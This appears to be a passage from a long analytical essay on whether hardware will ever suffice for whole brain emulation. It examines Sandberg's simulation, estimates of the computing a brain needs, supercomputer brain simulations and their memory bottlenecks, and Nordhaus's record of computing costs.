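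The slip may be only in the text. Sandberg may have written MIPS where he meant FLOP/s, which would make the threshold 10^27 FLOP/s. That is the requirement for level 8, which is close enough to level 7 to fit his word "roughly". The plot of successful runs next to his remark would thin out near 10^27 FLOP/s however the hardware developed, because only about 20 of the 100,000 runs draw a level finer than 8.

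Alternatively, he may have given the right number but the wrong level of brain detail. The median Koh–Magee ceiling multiplied by the smallest budget, $1 million, is 7.7 × 10^26 MIPS, almost exactly the threshold he gives, so the remark would make sense as a statement about hardware.

In both cases the simulation is sound and the published results are valid. The remark would still mislead a reader about which levels are feasible, because most projects could afford levels 7 and 8 according to the Koh–Magee data.

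The other possibility is that the program treated the roadmap's FLOP/s figures as if they were MIPS. Every brain in the simulation would then have required a million times too much computing power. The rough calculation gives an idea of what this would do:

| Chance of "never" | Koh–Magee | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Rough calculation, correct units | 5% | 39% |
| Rough calculation, requirement a million times too high | 19% | 77% |
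| Published by Sandberg | 20% | 51% |

The Koh–Magee result almost perfectly matches what a unit error would produce, while the Nordhaus result fits the correct units better. A mistake in converting the Koh–Magee data could explain both, since Sandberg switched to that data only in version 1.2 and the older Nordhaus figure would have been unaffected. This is a conjecture, and a match between a rough calculation and one published number is weak evidence for it.

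The 20% could also be correct if many of the ceilings bunch just above the 5th percentile instead of following a bell curve. The ceilings of fitted sigmoids can bunch like this, for example if many of the resampled datasets already show a slowdown.

If the error is in the simulation, the main result, the chance of "never" on the Koh–Magee data, would be closer to 5% than to 20%, and the gap between the two datasets' results would be even larger than it seems. Hardware would also be ready earlier, so the median arrival date would probably fall before 2064, and hardware would be the last of the three technologies to arrive in fewer than 56% of the successful runs.

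Sandberg's Matlab code would settle the matter, but it does not appear to be public. The paper does not link to it, and Oxford University's archive record for the paper does not mention any code or data. The model is simple enough that someone could rebuild it from the description and fit new curves to the Koh–Magee data. Until someone does, it is safer to allow that the 20% could be as low as about 5% on Sandberg's own assumptions.

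## Estimates of the computing a human brain needs

Because nobody has emulated a human brain, researchers estimate the computing power it would take by counting the parts a model would have to track and multiplying by the amount of arithmetic each part needs. Their estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. They disagree far more about which parts a model needs to include than about how many parts a brain has.

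### Counting parts and time steps

Sandberg and Bostrom calculate each requirement in their roadmap from three numbers:

requirement = number of parts × operations per part per time step × time steps per second

At level 5 (electrophysiology), the parts are compartments, short stretches of a neuron that each have their own voltage. The roadmap assumes 10^15 of them, or about 10,000 for each of 10^11 neurons. Each compartment takes 1,000 operations to update, and the model updates it 10,000 times a second because neuron voltages change within a fraction of a millisecond. The total is 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 FLOP/s.

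Level 6 divides the neurons into ten times as many compartments and tracks the concentrations of about 100 substances in each, for a total of 10^18 concentrations. With the same number of operations and time steps, the requirement is 10^25.

| Level | Parts | Operations per part per step | Steps per second | Product (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^19 |
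| 5 | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6 | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7 | 10^19 protein and metabolite levels | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 10 | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

Simulating the body and its surroundings would add almost nothing to the computing needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, less than a ten-millionth of what a level 5 emulation needs.

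Some of the factors are questionable. Carlsmith (2020) points out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that the factors for level 4 multiply to 10^19, but the roadmap's published requirement is 10^18.

For level 5, the roadmap lists the 1,000 operations as the number needed per millisecond but multiplies them as if they were needed per time step, and each millisecond has ten steps. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard equations for a compartment's voltage, take about 120 operations per step, according to a count that Carlsmith cites. With that count, level 5 needs 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about an eighth of the published requirement. An appendix to the roadmap gives a third figure for the same 10^15 compartments, 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, apparently because it treats operations per millisecond as operations per second.

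These corrections shrink the gap between levels 4 and 5 from 10,000-fold to about 100-fold. In the rough calculation based on the Nordhaus data, the chance that emulation never arrives would rise from 4% to about 10% at level 4 and fall from 43% to about 31% at level 5. With the Koh–Magee data, neither chance would change by more than about one percentage point.

The level 6 figure looks too high for a different reason. It is based on the assumption that updating one concentration takes as much arithmetic as updating all the electrical activity in a compartment. If updating a concentration took 10 operations instead of 1,000, level 6 would need about 2 × 10^23 FLOP/s, including the electrical activity, which is a fiftieth of the published requirement.

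### The workshop poll

The level of detail is the key input to Sandberg's simulation, and it is based on the informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop. The roadmap does not include the number of respondents or the wording of the question, and it describes the answers only as estimates of the "required resolution" for emulation.

The acknowledgements name thirteen workshop participants, including neuroscientists but also the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord. If all thirteen answered, the consensus for levels 4 to 6 was the view of about nine people, with two dissenters on each side. Carlsmith adds that strong selection effects probably influenced who attended. People who consider emulation hopeless had little reason to go.

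Participants who agreed on the range may still have meant different things by it. The neuroscientist John Fiala, who introduced the scale of levels, thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one brain, but that a full account of ion channels, chemical messengers inside cells and random synaptic transmission would probably take level 6 or finer. Others put the minimum for individual properties at level 5.

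Early emulations might also need more detail than later ones, because modellers would not yet know which details were irrelevant. The two participants who mentioned levels 8 and 9 had this in mind, and thought that a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. The mature level matters more for the chance that hardware never suffices, provided that researchers can learn from smaller brains what to leave out.

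Sandberg's bell curve gives levels 8 and above a combined weight of about 0.6%, although perhaps two people in thirteen thought this much detail might be needed at first. An informal poll of so few people cannot justify such thin tails.

### Two cases from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues regard hardware requirements as radically uncertain, but they work through two cases to give readers some reference points.

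The lower-bound case uses the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models that produce spikes. Incoming signals raise the neuron's voltage, which drains away between signals, and the neuron fires and resets when the voltage passes a threshold. Each synapse responds to a spike with a current that rises and then fades.

The moderately complex case divides each neuron into five compartments and applies the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to each. The modeled synapses also weaken with use and recover over the following seconds. Five compartments are probably enough to capture some of the computation in dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its input.

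Emulating the human brain at moderate complexity takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its 86 billion neurons take about 3.5 million FLOP/s each, or 3 × 10^17 in total. Its 170 trillion synapses take only 80,000 FLOP/s each but account for 98% of the total. The report's companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), rounds the requirement for a human-scale model to about 10^19.

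This is about 700 times less than the roadmap's requirement for level 5, even though both models use the same kind of equations. The roadmap divides each neuron into 10,000 compartments instead of five. "Level 5" specifies which physical processes a model includes but not the number of compartments per neuron, which alone can change the requirement by orders of magnitude.

Zanichelli and colleagues note that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments, the neurons would take a hundred times more computing, but the total would triple, to about 4 × 10^19, if the computing for synapses stayed the same. That total would still be more than 200 times below the roadmap's level 5 estimate.

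If the five-compartment model were enough, the chance that whole brain emulation never arrives for lack of computing power would be roughly 2% on the Koh–Magee data and 11% on the Nordhaus data. But both cases omit neuromodulators, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and long-term changes in the synapses, all of which an emulated person may need. Without the synaptic changes, an emulation could not form new memories.

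The two cases cover only the computing needed to run a finished model. Fitting the model to experimental data could also take a lot of computing, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how much.

### From operations to chips

The forum post that priced an emulation at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour also calculates how many H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, the moderately complex case would need. That case requires 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and an H100 performs 67 trillion FLOP/s of general-purpose arithmetic, so it would take about 200,000 chips.

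The H100 is much faster at multiplying dense grids of numbers than at other calculations, and this is most of what current AI systems need. A brain's wiring is too sparse and irregular to benefit much from this speed. Zanichelli and colleagues put the capacity of a cluster of 100,000 H100s at more than 10^20 FLOP/s, which would be ample for emulating a human brain. The cluster's general-purpose circuits provide only about 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or twice that at the lower precision they assume, which would be barely enough.

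A better algorithm could save far more than a better chip. The 200,000 figure assumes that the program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although a typical synapse receives only about one spike a second. In an event-driven simulation, the program leaves a synapse alone until a spike arrives and then calculates in one go how its state has changed since the last one. This takes about 100 operations per spike:

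- updating all synapses on a fixed clock: 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- updating them only when spikes arrive: 1.7 × 10^14 × 1 × 100 = 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s

The neurons still need 3 × 10^17, because their voltages change continuously. The total therefore falls about 40-fold, not 800-fold, not counting any extra work to pass spikes between chips.

After adding long-term plasticity and using lower precision for most of the numbers, the post estimates that 10,000 to 40,000 chips are needed, with memory rather than arithmetic as the limit. Estimates below 40,000 assume that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the brain behaves, which nobody has shown for a biophysical model. The post's author worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote most of the appendices, where the chip arithmetic appears. The multiplications are easy to check by hand, but the figure of 100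 operations per spike is the post's own count. Zanichelli and colleagues also used language models to draft parts of their report and extract data, and say they checked the output.

At El Capitan's price-performance, the arithmetic would cost about $5.6 billion for the clock-driven version and about $130 million for the event-driven version. The second figure is already within the range of budgets in Sandberg's simulation. If such a model were enough to emulate a person, the cost of arithmetic could hardly rule emulation out, even if computing never became cheaper.

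Event-driven simulation helps less with finer models, which need more computing. At the roadmap's level 5, nearly all the work goes into compartments whose voltages change constantly, so there are few idle parts to skip. Zanichelli and colleagues make the same point about Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, and add that dense networks with many spikes also benefit less.

### Matching a brain's abilities takes less than copying it

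Carlsmith's estimate is far lower than most of the roadmap's. After consulting more than 30 experts, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He saw an under 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

Carlsmith gets his main range by counting spikes. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives on average between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second. He favours this low rate partly because spikes use so much energy that the brain could not sustain many more of them. At this rate, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. If each takes between 1 and 100 operations to process, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, which also allows for learning and for computing when neurons fire.

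Carlsmith's question is about abilities such as writing software or reviewing a scientific paper. A program passes if it turns the same inputs into equally good outputs, by whatever method. He compares this to asking how many bricks it takes to build a bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. The brick bridge can have a different design as long as it carries the traffic.

An emulation has to work like the original brain and match one particular person. A generic brain would be enough for Carlsmith's estimate, which explicitly excludes consciousness and personal identity. If a simplified neuron model slightly changed someone's temper or sense of humour, the simulated brain could still review papers just as well, but it would be a worse emulation.

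Carlsmith reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the computation needed to reproduce the brain's functions at 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second, but allowed up to 10^19 for simulating somebody's personality. The higher figure, which is close to the 2025 report's moderately complex case, includes 1,000 calculations for every spike that reaches a synapse, to account for complicated interactions in the dendrites.

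A successful emulation would have the original brain's abilities, so it would need at least as much computing as the most efficient program with those abilities. Carlsmith's estimate suggests that this minimum is low but gives little indication of how much more computing an emulation would need.

### The case for coarse models

Simple models predict the behaviour of real neurons fairly well. Carlsmith cites a review by Richard Naud and Wulfram Gerstner in which simplified models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and 60% to 100% in one type of inhibitory neuron. In another study, a model with a single non-linear step for the whole dendritic tree predicted the voltage of a much more detailed model with over 90% accuracy.

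These results are weaker than they look. In the experiments that Naud and Gerstner reviewed, researchers injected current directly into the cell bodies of neurons in a dish, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites. The second result compares one model with a more detailed one, and nobody knows how closely the detailed model matches a real neuron. Neuroscientists also cannot record all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain, so they cannot yet test any model on the full range of signals it would normally receive.

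A more general argument is that the brain is too robust for behaviour to depend on the exact state of each molecule. Molecules jostle at random, synapses often fail to transmit, and spikes arrive slightly early or late. If behaviour did depend on such detail, this constant noise would make it erratic, yet people think coherently. Many can still think and speak after losing a substantial amount of brain tissue.

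Sandberg and Bostrom use the brain's noise to set a realistic standard for success. Brains probably have chaotic dynamics, so no model could track the original brain exactly for long. But if a model's errors are smaller than the brain's noise, its behaviour is practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. By this standard, a model can leave out a lot of molecular detail, as long as the omissions don't consistently push behaviour in one direction.

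Energy also limits how much computation the brain can do. Carlsmith reports Sandberg's estimate that the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can perform no more than about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second under the Landauer limit. The published requirements for level 6 and above all far exceed this limit, which suggests that the brain can be described in a way that needs less computation. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, and it doesn't show that anyone can find such a description.

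### The case for finer ones

Dendrites are the strongest reason to doubt the simplest models. A pyramidal neuron does more than add up its inputs. Signals that arrive close together on the same branch can trigger a local spike, so the effect of an input depends on where and when it arrives. David Beniaguev and colleagues, whose work Carlsmith discusses, needed a seven-layer artificial neural network to reproduce the input-output behavior of one detailed pyramidal-neuron model to the millisecond.

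Carlsmith estimates that networks of this kind need between 10^7 and 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. For 86 billion neurons, that is roughly 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Dendritic computation is thus a good argument against the models that require the least computing power, but even the top of this range is slightly below the corrected requirement for level 5.

The computing needed to model the chemistry of synapses is harder to bound. A synapse releases its chemical messenger at random, with a probability that depends on its recent history. Carlsmith guesses that a model can imitate this with little computing by drawing random numbers. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist he interviewed, thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complex ways.

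Long-term plasticity is the most serious omission from current models, because without it an emulated person could not learn anything that lasts. In the simplest rules, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. At about 100 operations per spike, such a rule would add only about 10^16 FLOP/s to the 2025 report's moderately complex case, a tiny increase. However, Zanichelli and colleagues note that simple rules do not capture how learning depends on spike frequency and bursts.

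A faithful emulation may have to include the proteins that a neuron makes when it stores a memory. Drugs that act on particular molecules can change mood or block new memories, so errors at this scale could produce an emulation that thinks fluently but gradually develops a different personality. "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" puts this detail at level 7 of its scale and estimates that it requires 10^26 FLOP/s.

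That figure assumes that the computer updates every protein level 10,000 times a second, as it does for voltages. Many protein levels change over minutes or hours. If one update a second were enough, the 10^19 protein and metabolite levels would need 10^22 FLOP/s instead of 10^26. The real reduction would be smaller, because some proteins respond within milliseconds. Even so, an emulation with protein-level detail could need far less computing than the published figure.

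The highest estimate based on a specific biological theory comes from the physicist Jack Tuszynski. Microtubules are protein filaments that help cells keep their shape, and Tuszynski treated their building blocks as bits that switch within nanoseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom list his estimate as 10^28 FLOP/s, while Carlsmith lists it as 10^21, ten million times lower. The higher figure fits Sandberg and Bostrom's description better, because 8 × 10^19 bits that could each switch a billion times a second would perform nearly 10^29 operations per second.

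If emulation needed 10^28 FLOP/s, the chance that it never arrives would be roughly 19% on the Koh–Magee data and 82% on the Nordhaus data. But a brain that performed 10^28 irreversible operations a second would give off at least 10 megawatts of heat. The switching would have to be almost perfectly reversible, or most of it would have to be irrelevant to what the brain computes. Either way, 10^28 FLOP/s is a poor guide to what an emulation needs.

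The arguments for modeling the brain in more detail are therefore stronger than the arguments that emulation needs vastly more computing. Dendrites justify using more detailed models than the simplest ones of neurons, and simulating learning may well require modeling chemistry. But a model would need far more than 10^22 FLOP/s only if it had to simulate a great deal of that chemistry at the speed of electrical signals, and there is little evidence that this is necessary.

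### Experiments that would narrow the range

The most direct way to test how much detail an emulation needs is to model one small brain at several levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom propose starting with a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution, then simplifying it step by step until its behaviour changes noticeably. The last version that still behaves correctly shows how much detail that brain needs.

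The main obstacle is a lack of data, not computing power. If the estimate for a human brain is scaled down by the number of neurons, a level 7 model of the worm *C. elegans* would need about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a fifth of what the supercomputer El Capitan can do. But many different sets of model parameters can reproduce the same recording of a brain at rest, so a coarse model might fit the recording well even if it misrepresents how the brain works.

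Researchers have to interfere with the brain to tell the candidate models apart. They can use optogenetics, which Zanichelli and colleagues recommend, to switch individual neurons on or off with light, then check which models predict the effect on the rest of the network.

Existing benchmarks cannot yet settle the question. ZAPBench, one of the most advanced, tests how well models predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons of a larval zebrafish from the previous 10 seconds. It samples the activity only once a second, so it can't be used to check whether a model gets the timing of individual spikes right, and that timing is where neuron models should differ.

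A useful comparison would also include learning and individuality. Researchers could train an animal, scan its brain, and check whether a model at each level retains what the animal learned. They could then let the model keep learning and check whether it changes as real animals do. A model that passes these tests but resembles the scanned animal no more than it resembles others of the species would still fail the roadmap's standard for emulating an individual.

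Results from worms may not carry over to people, because human neurons are larger and have more elaborate dendrites. Experiments on pieces of mammalian cortex could partly address this by testing how many compartments a model of a pyramidal neuron needs. The difference between the 2025 report's five compartments and the roadmap's 10,000 accounts for most of the difference between the estimates of 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP/s.

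## What large brain simulations have run on real machines

Counting operations on paper leaves out storing the network and moving signals around it, which a real machine also has to do. The four supercomputer runs in the table show how demanding these two tasks are. A GPU is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, and a node is one of the thousands of linked computers that make up a supercomputer.

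| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain, human scale | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simple spiking | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 s |
| Visual areas of macaque cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Simple spiking | 32 GPUs | about 15 s |
| Mouse cortex | over 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments, ion flows | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | about 32 s |
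| CerebroSim, human scale | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Simple spiking | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | not reported |

None of the three runs with a known speed kept up with real time, which Sandberg's simulation requires.

### The Digital Brain

Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, built their network from magnetic resonance scans of one of the authors. They divided the brain into about 24,000 small blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used a scan of the nerve fibres to set the probability that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire models, which the program updates once per simulated millisecond.

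Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 seconds at 15 and 119 seconds at 30. Four times as many spikes less than doubled the time. A straight line through the first and last figures suggests that the simulation would still take about 49 seconds if no neurons fired, so much of the time probably goes to work largely unrelated to spikes, such as synchronizing the 14,012 GPUs.

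Arithmetic can account for very little of the run time. A neuron of this type takes at most about 40 operations per simulated millisecond, or 3.4 × 10^15 per simulated second for the whole brain. At 7 spikes per neuron per second, the synapses receive about 3.3 × 10^14 spikes each simulated second, which adds a similar number of operations if each spike takes ten. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) estimates the machine's speed at roughly a tenth of exascale, or 10^17 FLOP/s. At full speed, the machine would finish the arithmetic for one simulated second in less than a tenth of a second. Even if the true operation count is ten times higher, the run took about a hundred times longer than its arithmetic required.

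Wang and Aimone estimate that the run included about a tenth of the brain's synapses, and conclude that the largest existing machines are roughly the right size to model all of them. That conclusion is fair for size but not for speed, because running this network in real time would take 65 times as much hardware, or about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s of rated capacity, even if speed rose in proportion to the number of chips. The roadmap's figure for a complete brain at this level of detail is 10^18 FLOP/s.

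### A mouse cortex with detailed neurons

In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes branching neurons divided into many compartments, with the program tracking ion flows and voltage in each compartment. The network covers 86 connected brain regions. The simulation ran about 32 times slower than a living mouse, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

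This run allows a rough check on the paper estimates for level 5 (electrophysiology). Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The run took 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, so it used about 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or about 26 billion per neuron. A human brain with 86 billion such neurons would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s to run in real time. That is a fifth of the roadmap's published requirement for level 5, close to the corrected one, and more than a hundred times the requirement for the 2025 report's five-compartment case.

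The check is crude because the speed and the slowdown come from different sources and may not describe exactly the same run. Human cortical neurons are also larger than mouse ones, while most neurons in a human brain are small cells in the cerebellum. But the result suggests that the corrected level 5 figure is about right for a model of this kind.

At the same efficiency, running that human model in real time would take about 300,000 Fugakus. The mouse simulation performed only about 2% of the arithmetic that its share of the machine theoretically could.

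### The runs and projections of 2025 and 2026

CerebroSim has about twice as many synapses as the Digital Brain and includes signal delays between neurons, which the Digital Brain leaves out. It sustained 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Feng and colleagues give a peak of about 120.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s per node, so the simulation ran at about 1.1% of its nodes' combined peak.

Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, estimate that the German supercomputer JUPITER could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. Their largest actual run had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of a different machine. For larger networks, they had four processes each build their share of the connections, as if thousands of others were doing the same, and measured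 the memory this took. No neurons fired during this, so the tests did not measure how fast such a network would run. News reports have described the projection as an actual run. Tangermann, for example, writes in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had demonstrated a network of this size running on JUPITER.

### Why a network of human size is not an emulation

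Neither human-scale model contains the wiring of an actual person. A block in the Digital Brain holds 3.6 million neurons on average, and the scans provide only averages for each block, so the program draws the individual connections and their strengths at random. A second draw would produce different synapses that fit the same scans equally well.

Lu and colleagues tuned a version of the model with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron to the author's brain scans, and found that much larger networks with the same statistics gave nearly the same scan signal. The match was close, with an average correlation of 0.93 at rest. But if a network with less than 1% of the neurons produces nearly the same signal, matching that signal doesn't show whether the remaining neurons are wired correctly.

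They also tested the model on a task in which the author rated how pleasant various pictures were. They worked out the input to the visual cortex from the author's scans, fed it into the model and let the activity spread. The simulated signal had an average correlation of 0.53 with the real one across the brain, and a statistical model predicted the ratings from the simulated signal with a correlation of 0.575. This is some evidence that the large-scale wiring carries information about the person, but it falls well short of the roadmap's standard for emulating an individual.

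Both models also lack learning, because their synapse strengths never change. Tangermann quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who says that researchers can run simulations the size of a brain but cannot simulate the brain itself.

The company Eon Systems runs a model of a fruit fly brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Its wiring is taken from electron microscope images of a fly's brain. The model has almost a million times fewer synapses than the Digital Brain, but it is closer to an emulation because its connections are those of a real brain. That doesn't establish whether it behaves like the fly for the same reasons, and the company had not released the part that connects the brain to a simulated body.

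### How memory holds up the processors

Simulations of this kind use so little of a machine's arithmetic because the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. The delay builds up in several steps:

1. **Storing the synapses.** A program needs to know each synapse's target, strength and usually its delay. Golosio and colleagues fitted about 2.5 billion synapses on a GPU with 64 gigabytes of memory in their main test. At that density, the brain's 170 trillion synapses would fill about 67,000 GPUs.
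2. **Fetching them.** When a neuron fires, the program has to look up thousands of synapses and update their target neurons, which are scattered across memory. Each fetch brings in only enough work for a few operations, so the processor finishes almost at once and waits for the next.
3. **Sending spikes between chips.** Many of the targets are on other nodes. In CerebroSim the average message is 357 bytes, while the network links approach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent individually, such messages would use about 4% of a link's capacity.
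4. **Waiting for the slowest.** A processor cannot go on to a later step until the spikes due in that step have arrived. Some brain regions fire more and have denser connections than others, so a few overloaded processors can delay all the rest.

The Digital Brain was short of memory. Each of its GPUs had 16 gigabytes, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another description of the system. Together, the GPUs had less than 5 bytes for each of the 47.8 trillion synapses, about enough for a single number. Golosio and colleagues say that the Digital Brain does not store information on individual synapses. Its neurons had at most about 1,000 synapses each on average, which Lu and colleagues attribute to limited bandwidth. Real neurons can have 10,000.

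CerebroSim speeds up communication by bundling small messages that are going the same way and using the natural delay of signals in the brain as time to deliver them. This made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard communication methods. CerebroSim can also avoid storing synapses by regenerating them from a random seed each time they are needed, which cut memory use to 22% of the original in one test.

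An emulation could not use that last method. It works because the synapses are random and never change, so the same seed always reproduces them. A particular person's synapses do not come from a seed, so the computer would have to store them all and update the stored values each time the person learned something.

Better hardware could help more. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes chips that keep the network in memory next to the processing circuits. It cites an earlier design that ran a model of a small patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time. A small patch is easier to simulate than a larger network because it needs few long-distance messages.

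### What the bottleneck does to a forecast

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the connections between chips, not raw processing power, are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. Both have also improved more slowly than processing power. According to their report, arithmetic speed has grown by a factor of 3.0 every two years, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and bandwidth between chips by 1.4.

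| | Growth per two years | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3.0 times | 4 years | 13 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 10 years | 29 years |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4 times | 14 years | 41 years |

If a simulation is a thousand times too slow because it is waiting for messages, a forecast based on operations per second would put the solution 28 years too early. (These rates describe the speed of hardware, not what a dollar buys.)

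Sandberg assumes that storage will suffice long before processing speed does, which is reasonable for disks. At 16 bytes per synapse, the brain's synapses would take up less than 3 petabytes, which a medium-sized data centre can store. But disks are far too slow to supply the processors with data, and large simulations run short of the memory that is fast enough.

Storing the scan is harder than storing the model. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 1.2 × 10^21 data points. At two bytes each, they would fill about 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Existing compression methods could shrink the data 128-fold, to about 19 exabytes, which is still very large but may be feasible to store.

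The bottleneck also weakens the assumption that money and price-performance are interchangeable. In Sandberg's model, a project with twice the budget gets twice the computing power. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, going from 2,304 nodes to 9,216 made the simulation about 3.7 times faster. Doubling the nodes again made it only about 50% faster, because the nodes could no longer finish communicating while they computed. For the whole brain, quadrupling the nodes to 18,432 still gave almost the full fourfold speedup. A rich project can therefore simulate a bigger brain more easily than it can speed up one of a given size, which it must do to reach real time.

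If a brain model could never use more than 1% of a machine's rated speed, the chance that emulation never arrives, in the rough calculation from the earlier sections, would rise from 5% to about 8% on the Koh–Magee data and from 39% to about 52% on the Nordhaus data. If arithmetic speed kept growing faster than bandwidth, the usable share would shrink and both chances would rise further.

This is probably too pessimistic for detailed models. At level 5, the roadmap assumes 1,000 operations per compartment at each step, so a processor does much more work on each piece of data it fetches. Wang and Aimone suspect that with learning and dendrites added, neurons would eventually take more computing to simulate than synapses. Operation counts are therefore most misleading for coarse models, which are the least likely to be permanently beyond the reach of computers. But this pattern may not be reliable,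 since the mouse cortex simulation used only 2% of Fugaku's arithmetic capacity despite its detailed neurons.

### Projected dates and the shortage of data

In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (2025), Jun Igarashi, a co-author of the Fugaku mouse simulation, extrapolates trends in supercomputing, classifying cell types, mapping wiring and recording the activity of many neurons. The paper projects that simulating the whole mouse brain at the level of cells will become feasible around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044 and a human brain probably after that.

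This projection is more informative than one based on computing power alone because it includes measurement. CerebroSim had reached human scale in number of neurons by 2026, but it lacked the measurements needed to copy an actual brain. "Later than 2044" could mean much later, because a human brain has more than 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain.

The projection assumes that the trends continue. Like Sandberg's exponential scenario, it can therefore give a late date but cannot give "never".

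Zanichelli and colleagues consider data a more fundamental limit than hardware at present. No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, and researchers rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same individual. People have fully checked the computer's tracing of the wiring for only about 2% of the roughly 100,000 neurons in a well-known cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. At $100 per neuron, checking a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, although a new AI system reportedly speeds up the work 84-fold.

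Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the mouse cortex simulation, told GeekWire that simulations on the scale of a monkey brain now look technically feasible, but that making them realistic would take much more experimental data and model building. The Allen Institute expects a human emulation to need roughly an entire data centre, and says that even with far more computing power, scientists might still not know what some neurons do. A 2026 review described in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* argues that the fidelity of a personal brain model depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure and keep measuring.

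All this is good evidence about what holds the field back today, but it does not settle whether the hardware will ever be good enough. Suppose price-performance levels off in 2050 at a tenth of what an emulation needs, and the data are complete in 2070. Until 2050, missing data would be the main barrier in the field's daily work, but when the scan was finished in 2070, no affordable machine could run it, then or later.

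The shortage of data can also make hardware look more adequate than it is. Modellers use simple, uniform neurons partly because nobody has the measurements needed for more realistic ones. Feng and colleagues left learning out of CerebroSim for this reason. With better data, modellers could justify adding dendrites, chemistry and changing synapses, and Wang and Aimone expect such additions could push the computing requirement far beyond today's supercomputers. The same data might instead show that most of this detail makes no difference to behaviour, which would lower the requirement.

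## The record of computing per dollar

Whether any project can ever afford the hardware for whole brain emulation depends on how much further computing per dollar rises. The main evidence is the record of past growth, which goes back to clerks who added columns of figures by hand.

### Two histories of the same machines

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, collected prices and speeds for calculating devices from the nineteenth century onwards. A draft of *The Progress of Computing* (2001), close to the version used for Sandberg's 51% figure, lists 107 devices. A 2002 revision lists 187, and *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) lists 253. The lists include any device with a usable price and speed, whether or not it was good value for its time.

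In the 2007 paper, one unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. The minicomputer that defines 1 MIPS is about 150 million times as fast. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus links several: addition times for the oldest devices, formulas based on memory and word length for early computers, and suites of real programs for later ones. Errors could build up across these links, so a colleague checked the result by timing a personal computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times in the linked index.

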